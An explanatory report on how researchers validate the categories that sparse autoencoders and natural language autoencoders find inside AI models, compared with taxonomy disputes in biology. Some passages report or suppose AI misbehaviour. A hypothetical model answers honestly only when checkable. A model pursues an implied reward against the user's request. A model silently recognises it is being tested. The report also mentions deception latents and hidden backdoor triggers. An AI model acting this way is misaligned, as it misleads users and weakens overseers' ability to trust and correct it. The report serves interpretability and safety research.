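# Validating the internal categories found in AI models when no correct labels exist

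## The problem and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Its designers choose how it learns but not what it learns, and the numbers have no labels. Researchers often interpret them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to sort the first network's internal activity into thousands or millions of categories. Nobody has a list of the correct categories to check the results against. Biologists had a similar problem when classifying organisms, and they argued for decades over what makes one grouping better than another.

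One such category came from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the numbers from the model's middle layer. One of the SAE's units responded to passages about train lines that cross a bridge, the underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, and an aqueduct. The researchers named this unit "transit infrastructure". It also responded to ferries and wormholes, and weakly to mechanics' instructions on which through-holes to use for which parts.

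The name fits most of the examples. "Ways of getting past an obstacle" would also fit, and it covers the wormholes better. "Bottlenecks" would fit too, since the writer calls the crossing a choke point in two of the strongest examples. Each name covers a different set of texts. The SAE supplies only a strength of response for each piece of text, not a name. Those strengths don't show whether Claude 3 Sonnet treats trains and wormholes alike at any later step, or whether the grouping is a by-product of the SAE's training.

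### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). This vector, called the activation, is a list of numbers with a fixed length, often several thousand. Interpretability researchers suppose that certain properties of the input, such as being in French or being about a bridge, leave a recognisable trace in the activation. They use the word "feature" for a property they suppose the model represents in this way.

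According to the linear representation hypothesis, the trace is a direction in the space of activations. Adding more of the direction to an activation pushes the model's output towards the property. Projecting the activation onto the direction (multiplying the two lists entry by entry, then adding up the products) gives the strength of the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. One counterexample to the strong version is that the activations for the days of the week form a circle in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The weak version is harder to refute because any counterexample can be treated as one of the features it doesn't cover.

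Lee and colleagues would fix this by limiting each claim to a named model, layer, feature and set of data. They also want researchers to state whether they mean that the feature can be read from the activation or that the model's later computation depends on it, since a feature can be readable even when later computation doesn't depend on it.

If the directions that represent features had to be perpendicular to one another, a vector of 1,000 numbers could hold only 1,000 features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store many more by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This would explain why a single neuron (one entry of the vector) can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Mixtures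 like this one led many researchers to look for features in directions instead of single neurons, though some still defend using neurons.

Features can be read accurately even when their directions overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. If "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), an activation with two units of "cat" and one of "happy" is (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to "happy", is 2, the amount of "cat". Its dot product with (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to "cat", is 1, the amount of "happy".

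This method fails with a third feature, because no direction in a plane is perpendicular to two different directions at once. Three features can still share the plane because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Suppose the three directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.6, −0.8), and only A is present, with strength 2. Projecting the activation (2, 0) onto the three directions gives 2, −1.2 and −1.2. Setting negative numbers to zero then gives the correct strengths. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.4 for each instead of 1. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, with room for many directions that overlap far less than these, so more features can be present together before the errors become serious.

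All this is still conjecture for large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition a hypothesis and point out that neurons can have mixed responses without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation. Suppose one neuron either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features each determine a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the error, so it favours the mixed neuron, even though the example involves no superposition. Barez and colleagues add that methods like the SAE can find interpretable directions even where superposition is absent. Interpretable results from an SAE are therefore only weak evidence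 for superposition, the hypothesis that motivated the method.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few directions from a large set, called the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. Many papers call these units "features", but that term assumes that each one corresponds to something the model represents. This report uses "latent" to avoid that assumption.

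The encoder works first. For each latent it computes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation x, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero (an operation with the name ReLU):

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

A latent with a result above zero is active, or "fires". The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength fᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant vector c:

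x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to lower a loss, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction, without reducing the number of active latents.

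The directions A, B and C can serve as a toy dictionary. The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, with all the constants set to zero and λ set to 0.2. For the activation (2.1, 0.1), the weighted sums are 2.1, −1.18 and −1.34, so only latent A fires, and the decoder returns (2.1, 0). The top row of the table gives the score for this reconstruction, and the other rows give the scores for two other reconstructions of the same activation.

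| Strengths of A, B, C | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 0, 0 | (2.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 2.175, 0.125, 0 | (2.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2.0, 0, 0 | (2.0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The version that understates A scores best, and the perfect copy scores worst because it needs a second latent. Researchers call this understatement shrinkage. Newer designs reduce it by enforcing sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the k strongest latents or learning a separate threshold for each latent.

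More importantly for validation, the loss depends only on the activation, its copy and the latents, not on what the model does with the activation afterwards. In the best-scoring row, the SAE has dropped the 0.1 in the second position. The loss would be the same even if a later layer of the model relied heavily on that 0.1. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because training doesn't use a latent's effects on the model's output, so those effects can serve as a check on the latent.

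Their 2023 paper applied the method to 512 neurons in a one-layer model and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported on dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. The average number of latents active on a token, called the dictionary's L0, was below 300. The share of the variation in the activations that the copies captured, called the explained variance, was at least 65%.

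Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues, who also acknowledged the lack of such a measure, used the training loss as a proxy because they had noticed that a low loss tended to go with latents they could interpret. The way researchers check latents has changed less since then than the architectures have. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models select an output language, uses dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, with hundreds active at a time. It still describes inspecting the inputs that most activate a latent as the way to check what the latent responds to.

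### Three things a category could match

A latent might match a pattern in the text, a distinction that the model computes with, or a word that people already have. Often it matches all three, which makes it easy to forget that each match is a separate fact. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge is a recurring subject in written English and has a name. When Templeton and colleagues raised the strength of the latent that responds to it, Claude 3 Sonnet's output also shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

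*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which help to describe the statistics of the activations, from "features of the model", which the model's own computation uses. Its simplest example is a model that takes in two numbers and treats them as unrelated, although every pair in the data happens to fall on one complicated curve. Because the activations are computed from the data, they contain the curve too, and a method that analyses only the activations will find it even though the model doesn't use it. Ordinary text is full of regularities, and a model of finite size can exploit only some of them. The post adds that the latents an SAE finds depend heavily on the text it was trained on. This is a problem for using them to describe the model, because the model's weights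 stay the same whatever text the SAE sees.

Another example from the same post shows how training an SAE to use few active latents can hide the categories the model itself uses. Suppose that a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and that its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", but then every object would activate two latents. It could instead learn one latent for each combination, so that every object would activate only one.

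The loss is lower when latents represent combinations. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of length 1, rebuilding a blue square from separate "blue" and "square" latents adds a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent that points along their sum rebuilds it equally perfectly with a penalty of √2 λ, about 1.41λ. So the SAE ends up with a "blue square" latent that matches a real pattern in the data and has a clear English name, although no later layer tests for blue squares. Reading the texts on which the latent fires would never expose the mistake, since all of them would contain a blue square.

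A sensible human label can also make a well-organised representation look poor if it doesn't match how the network divides things. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network that had learned from lists of moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, to tell which squares held black discs and which held white. The probes were right only 62–75% of the time, which might have suggested that the network had no linear representation of the board. When the researchers trained probes to tell "mine" from "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99% in the fourth layer, because the network represented whose disc was on each square rather than its colour. This accuracy shows only that the division can be read from the activations. Showing that the network depends on it requires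 intervening on them.

"Mine" and "yours" are ordinary words, but other concepts in a network may have no natural human description. Barez and colleagues allow for this possibility when they define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information. They also observe that most interpretability research concentrates on concepts that people readily understand. Their own survey shows the same tendency, since a few paragraphs after that definition they reserve the word "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts.

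Even when the targets are distinguished, it can be hard to tell why a single latent behaves oddly. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why a latent responds weakly to texts that its name doesn't cover, as the transit latent did to through-holes. The strength of the response may reflect how confidently the model has detected the concept. The latent may respond most to central examples and less to related ones. The SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features, or overlapping directions may interfere with one another inside the model. The name may also be slightly wrong. So the fault might lie with the model, the SAE or the name, and we can't tell which from the texts alone.

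Barez and colleagues define the correct answer as a true dictionary D* such that each activation equals D* times a sparse list of strengths, plus noise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would succeed if it recovered D*, apart from the order and scale of the latents. Mathematical guarantees of recovery exist for dictionaries whose directions overlap little, but the directions in a large language model probably overlap too much for those guarantees to apply. There may also be no D*. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They left the question open, though they thought that similar features in different models counted in favour of the first view. Comparisons with randomly initialised networks can discredit a method, but they don't supply a true dictionary.

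The uncertainty is tolerable in a readable summary of what a model does, but it is more serious for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers and users intend. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes tasks that start with a known concept from tasks that aim to discover one. SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods when the concept is known in advance. The paper supports using them for discovery, such as when an auditor wants to find a previously unknown concept that biases a model's output.

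On that view, a dictionary of only familiar concepts would be of limited use, because an auditor could train a probe for each one directly. Suppose a model answers honestly when the reader could easily check the answer and carelessly otherwise. The relevant concept is "checkable by this reader", which few people would think to search for. A latent that tracked this concept might fire on tax records, football scores and train times. A reviewer might label the latent "facts and figures" or discard it as a jumble.

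Familiar labels can also mislead. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things. Barez and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a stand-in for the model, so failing to find a "deception" mechanism in the SAE does not show that the model lacks one.

### The dispute in biology

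Taxonomists, the biologists who name and group organisms, also had no correct labels to check their groups against. An organism's ancestry might supply them, but biologists have to infer ancestry, largely from the same traits they use for grouping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) describes a dispute over classification among three schools, which began in the late 1950s and which some historians call the Systematics Wars. Under the heading of natural kinds, philosophers discuss whether any such groups exist independently of the people who draw them.

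Phenetics, or numerical taxonomy, classifies organisms by overall similarity. Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath, who set out the programme in a 1963 textbook, doubted that anyone knew enough about ancestry to base a classification on it. They also objected that taxonomists too often settled disputes by the standing of the person making the claim. They proposed measuring many characters, giving none of them extra weight based on ancestry, and finding clusters with a calculation anyone could repeat.

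Cladistics admits only monophyletic groups, or clades, each of which consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. Its founding text, by Willi Hennig, appeared in German in 1950 and in a later version in 1966. A group made up of birds and bats does not qualify, because flight arose separately in the two lineages. Such similarity is called convergence, whereas homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. A group of sharks and pufferfish does not qualify either, because it leaves out frogs and other four-limbed animals that descend from the same ancestor. The rule also implies that birds are dinosaurs if they descend from dinosaurs, which people find odd.

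Evolutionary taxonomy classifies organisms by both the order in which their lineages branched and how much they changed afterward. Its advocates included Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson, and it was the closest of the three to established practice. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but Mayr kept crocodiles among the reptiles and put birds in a separate group of the same rank, because birds had acquired many new adaptations and crocodiles had not.

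Cladistics largely won the argument over names. When biologists today name a group above the level of species, they nearly always mean a monophyletic one. Phenetic techniques are still used for some tasks, such as telling closely related species apart. Joseph Felsenstein, a biologist who works on methods for inferring evolutionary trees, has suggested that the victory matters less than it seems, because biologists now reason from the trees themselves and seldom from the classification. He calls this view the "It-Doesn't-Matter-Very-Much school". A minority, the pattern cladists, treat a tree as a summary of how characters are distributed among organisms and reject the premise that it reconstructs history. Their position raises a question close to the one that Bricken and colleagues declined to answer about features.

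## Judging features by human labels and descriptions

Researchers have no true dictionary to compare latents against, so they use things people can supply, such as written descriptions and labelled examples. They can run these comparisons on thousands of latents, but the results depend partly on human vocabulary.

### How the scores work

In automated interpretability, a language model reads the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and describes what they have in common. Another model uses this description to predict where the latent will fire in new texts. The score measures how well the predictions match the latent's actual behaviour. OpenAI researchers proposed the method for single neurons in 2023, and it has since become standard for SAE latents (Tian, Tian and Hu, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025). A good score doesn't guarantee that the description is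 right. If a latent fires on umbrellas, and nearly every text about umbrellas mentions rain, "rain" will predict the latent almost as well as "umbrellas".

Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. Researchers take texts already labelled for that concept, such as whether a named person is a basketball player. They find the one or few latents that best separate the labelled groups and train a simple classifier on those alone. If one latent is enough to classify new texts correctly, the dictionary contains something close to a "basketball player" category. SAEBench, a benchmark that combines many tests of SAEs, includes both sparse probing and automated interpretability. A latent can do well at sparse probing and still be less accurate than a classifier trained on the raw activations.

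Researchers can also score latents directly against annotations. People mark whether a concept is present in each text or image, and the researchers count how often the latent fires in the same places. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on marked cases. Recall is the share of marked cases on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

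Suppose annotators mark 100 of 1,000 passages as sarcastic. A strict latent fires only on the clearest cases, while a loose latent fires on more passages but makes more mistakes.

| Latent | Passages it fires on | Sarcastic among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 22 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Loose | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The loose latent has the higher F1, but the strict one can score higher on automated interpretability. Suppose the predicting model recognises sarcasm perfectly and is given equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, drawn at random. For the strict latent, it is right on 91% of the firing passages. It is also right on 92% of the non-firing ones, because the 80 sarcastic passages that the latent misses are a small share of the 978 it doesn't fire on. Its overall accuracy is about 91%, against 78% for the loose latent,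 so a description can score very well even when the latent misses four in five sarcastic passages.

None of these numbers shows whether the misses come from the model, the SAE or the name.

### Matching latents to annotated photographs

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, scored latents this way for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, which turn a picture into a vector. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on photographs of birds, annotated for 312 attributes such as a striped breast, and photographs of everyday scenes, labelled for 80 kinds of object.

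Because an SAE may split one concept into several latents, the researchers let a small group of latents stand for each concept. Their procedure picks the latent that best matches the annotations, sets aside the images it covers, and looks for another latent that matches the rest. It stops when adding another latent no longer raises F1. In the sarcasm example, three strict latents with no overlap would catch 60 of the 100 cases with 6 false alarms, raising F1 from 0.33 to 0.72. For every SAE design tested, groups of up to three latents matched the annotations better than single latents did. With up to 20 latents allowed per concept, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer.

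Larger dictionaries also produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an SAE with random, untrained weights. The trained SAEs still scored above this baseline, but well below classifiers trained with labels directly on the image vectors. The latents therefore recovered only part of the information about the attributes that the vectors contained.

A latent can still match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labelled object. One latent matched the label "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one showed no ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph without changing anything else. After discarding failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They measured how often the matching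 latents switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared.

The two measures often diverged. For one SAE design on the CLIP bird vectors, the match with annotations kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. For the CLIP scene vectors, the SAEs that matched the labels better did not respond better to edits. The researchers concluded that moderate dictionary sizes offer the best compromise. Their edits are a better test than matching alone because they change an attribute while keeping the features that usually appear with it. But the edits change only the input, so they can show that a latent tracks striped breasts without showing whether CLIP uses that category for anything.

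### Whether a latent fires on all its cases

Klotz and colleagues could count a latent's misses because annotators had marked every image. Most latents in a language model have no such annotations. Tian and colleagues therefore gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a latent and asked it for 10 new texts of the same kind. They call the share of these new texts that activate the latent its sensitivity. They left out any description of the latent, since adding one in early trials had made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

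They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and removed those that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the snippets were cut short, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Across a family of SAEs for the same model, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs that fit both.

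The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate their latents with snippets that had succeeded, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

This rules out careless text generation as the main explanation. The latents may still be sound, because the annotators judged likeness by human standards, and a latent that follows a distinction people don't notice would also fire on only some of these texts. The filtering also removed about four in five latents from the largest SAEs, mostly ones that are rare or depend on longer context, and a latent for an unfamiliar category could easily be either.

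### Categories without a name

The main objection to all these scores can be set out in steps:

1. The score for a latent depends on its agreement with a label, a description or a human sense of which cases are alike.
2. Labels and descriptions draw on categories that people already have, even when a language model writes them, because it learned to write from human text.
3. A model may use a category that people don't have.
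4. A latent that followed this category perfectly would agree only partly with any available label, and so would a latent that followed nothing in particular.
5. A low score therefore can't distinguish a real but unnamed category from noise.

A latent can also score highly against the wrong label. Everyday English has no word for the group made up of birds and crocodiles, which are close relatives. Suppose a latent fires on every species in both groups and nothing else. There are roughly 11,000 living species of bird and fewer than 30 of crocodiles and their close relatives, so the latent would match the label "bird" with a precision above 99% and perfect recall. A researcher would call it a bird latent with a few errors and treat the crocodiles as noise, even though they are what distinguishes the latent's category from "bird".

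Klotz and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. The latents that best matched "orange upperparts" fired strongly on birds that were orange underneath. Those activations counted as errors, although "orange plumage" describes the latents well. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't match a latent to a concept missing from the annotations, and they suspect that some unmatched latents capture background properties that matter to the model.

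The objection is strongest against fixed lists of labels. Written descriptions are more flexible because they can combine words. English has no single word for "facts this reader could easily check", but the phrase is clear enough for a second model to use. So the fourth step fails whenever a phrase can describe the feature, provided the model writing the description produces that phrase.

Defenders of labels can reply that they provide a fair minimum check. CLIP's vectors contain enough information for an ordinary classifier to find many of the bird attributes, so it is reasonable to ask whether the SAE recovers them too. Klotz and colleagues also found that scores based on labels dropped clearly for untrained SAEs and random activations, while some measures that use no labels barely changed. This defence works for a dictionary as a whole, because one that misses most of the attributes in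 the vectors has lost information, whatever else it contains, but a low score means much less for a single latent.

*Position*, the paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, avoids part of the problem by testing descriptions against real-world data. In one of its examples, researchers train an SAE on vectors for news headlines, keep the latents that predict how much readers engage with a headline, and have a language model describe them. They can then relabel the headlines using only the descriptions and check whether the concepts predict engagement. This check doesn't use the latents, so an unreliable one does little harm. The procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

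According to a footnote, "unknown" here means only that the researcher can't specify the concept beforehand, though it may be familiar once found. The concept "surprise" would qualify if nobody had expected it to predict clicks. A latent that no description fits would yield no hypothesis. A successful hypothesis about headlines shows that a concept helps predict readers' clicks, but it doesn't show that the network that produced the vectors uses that concept.

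### Natural language autoencoders

The hardest case for the objection is a method that learns without labels but expresses everything in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA replaces the SAE's list of active latents with a short English text.

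It has two modules, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy of that model. It receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, without the original text or activation, and turns it back into a vector. For an activation h, a description z and a reconstruction R(z), training tries to lower the average of

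‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbalizer affects the error only through its choice of words, so it is trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation. If one leads to an error of 0.3 and another to 0.5, training makes the wording of the first description more likely.

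This objective does not require readable English. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. Explained variance rose from 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end of reinforcement learning. No person labelled an activation, but human vocabulary entered through the summaries, the penalty and the copied model's earlier training data.

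Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions were informative using five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one of these tests, which uses a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square always marks the right answer or always marks a wrong one, and the description should reveal which. Scores on all five tests rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

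The researchers also looked for a private code between the modules. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But the descriptions often included false claims. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Deleting false claims damaged the reconstructions less than deleting true ones, but deleting false claims related to the subject did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. This suggests that the reconstructor can use a wrong but related name to produce roughly the right activation. If so, an NLA could reconstruct an unnamed category well while describing it as the most similar category that has a name.

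### Checking the descriptions by other means

Because of such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the descriptions as hypotheses and tested several by other methods. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are strong support because they exist independently of the NLA.

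In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to an output, and found the same explanation.

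The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes to related words. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit did not mention any number to output. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through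 Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this links the activation to the choice of number, but question whether it shows a belief about rewards. The added vector might instead act like an extra instruction in the prompt, or like a push towards certain outputs. They argue more broadly that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

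Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about the finding that matters most for safety testing, which is that NLA descriptions often suggested Opus 4.6 recognised a test when its written reasoning gave no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned being evaluated. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced such a suspicion, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate also moved as expected when they steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and it fell or stayed level when they made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation encoding "this prompt looks artificial" would behave in the same way. The experiments show that the NLA detects something related to testing, but more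 than one interpretation of it fits the results.

Later studies also suggest that a description can allow good reconstruction without being true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The measure of false claims is harsh, because it can count a correct statement about the open model's predictions as unsupported. But when the researchers trained new NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

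The starting summaries also matter. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA that began with entirely implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as NLAs with a plausible start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction evidently doesn't ensure that the statements are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that audits based on reconstruction scores depend only on the two modules, so they can't test a description against anything the original model does.

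Bazzani and Mossing found better evidence that NLAs reveal something inside the model. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essayist's native language was. The model did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. They also tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. On some other tests, including the one on historical periods, scores later fell while reconstruction continued to improve.

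All of these tests use answers that people can state in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations can't be put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into a model. Their NLAs leave 20–40% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Some of that may be information that English can't describe well, and some may be error that more training would remove, but the reconstruction score doesn't separate the two.

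## Grouping by overall similarity

Labels and descriptions favour categories that people already have. Phenetics and SAEs both find categories by calculation instead, so many of the arguments over phenetics also apply to SAEs.

### From characters to a tree

Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath's method starts with a table. The taxonomist chooses many characters, such as details of anatomy or behaviour, and codes each one as a number for every organism. The invented table below has ten yes-or-no characters for a typical lizard, crocodile and bird. A real study would use far more characters and organisms.

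| Character | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales over most of the body | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Teeth | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Walks on four legs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feathers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes its own body heat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four-chambered heart | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard eggshell | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks after eggs and young | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives largely in water | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eyes and nostrils on top of the head | 0 | 1 | 0 |

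A similarity coefficient then turns each pair of columns into one number. The simple matching coefficient is the share of characters on which two organisms agree:

S = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

Here a is the number of characters that both organisms have, d is the number that both lack, and b and c are the numbers that only one or only the other has. The lizard and the crocodile both have three characters and both lack two, so their similarity is 5/10, or 0.5. The crocodile and the bird score 0.3, and the lizard and the bird score 0.2.

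The usual way to turn these scores into a tree is UPGMA, the "unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean". It converts each similarity into a distance, 1 − S, and joins the closest pair into a group. The distance from the new group to any other organism is the average of its members' distances. UPGMA repeats these joins until all the organisms are in one tree. Here, the lizard and the crocodile join at a distance of 0.5, and the bird joins them at (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75.

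The tree loses some information because it puts the bird equally far from both reptiles, while the table puts it closer to the crocodile. The cophenetic correlation measures this loss. PRIMER-e's *Cophenetic correlation*, a help page for a statistics package, defines it as the Pearson correlation between the original distances and the distances through the tree. For the three animals, the correlation between (0.5, 0.7, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.75, 0.75) is 0.94. A value near 1 means the tree summarizes the distances well.

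### Why the pheneticists wanted a calculation

*Well-Structured Biology* (Sterner, 2014) describes the practice Sokal and Sneath hoped to replace. George Gaylord Simpson had listed eight steps of classification, from selecting organisms to naming groups, but he expected taxonomists to follow them with "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking", and he defended the artistic side of the work. Ernst Mayr advised beginners to find a good treatise and learn from its example. Under this practice, two entomologists could classify the same insects by different procedures and principles. If both publish a character table, a similarity coefficient and a clustering rule, an outsider can find the entry they disagree about instead of judging them by reputation.

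The pheneticists also had practical reasons for leaving ancestry out. Arthur Cain, who studied land snails, had few fossils to work with. His collaborator G. A. Harrison was interested in the ancient human skulls from Mount Carmel, but anthropologists had no justifiable way to tell which measurements were significant for evolution. Cain and Harrison, Sneath, and Sokal with Charles Michener independently developed similar methods and published them within thirteen months of one another, in 1957 and 1958.

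Sokal and Sneath also wanted to avoid circular reasoning, so they grouped organisms by similarity alone and asked about evolution afterwards. Biologists infer ancestry from traits, and they also use ancestry to decide which traits to trust. Willi Hennig, the founder of cladistics, defended this practice under the name "reciprocal illumination". He quoted an ethnographer's reply that the charge of circularity "applies logically, but not to practical investigation". If groups based on similarity alone match a proposed history, the match is some evidence for the history, because nobody used the history to make the groups.

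The argument for equal weighting was that it avoids counting the same evidence twice. Sneath (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that he couldn't decide how to weight the characters of a genus of bacteria until he realised that a character seems important because it goes along with many others. For example, feathers seem important because animals with feathers also share beaks, wings and much else. If those traits are already in the table, giving feathers extra weight would count them again.

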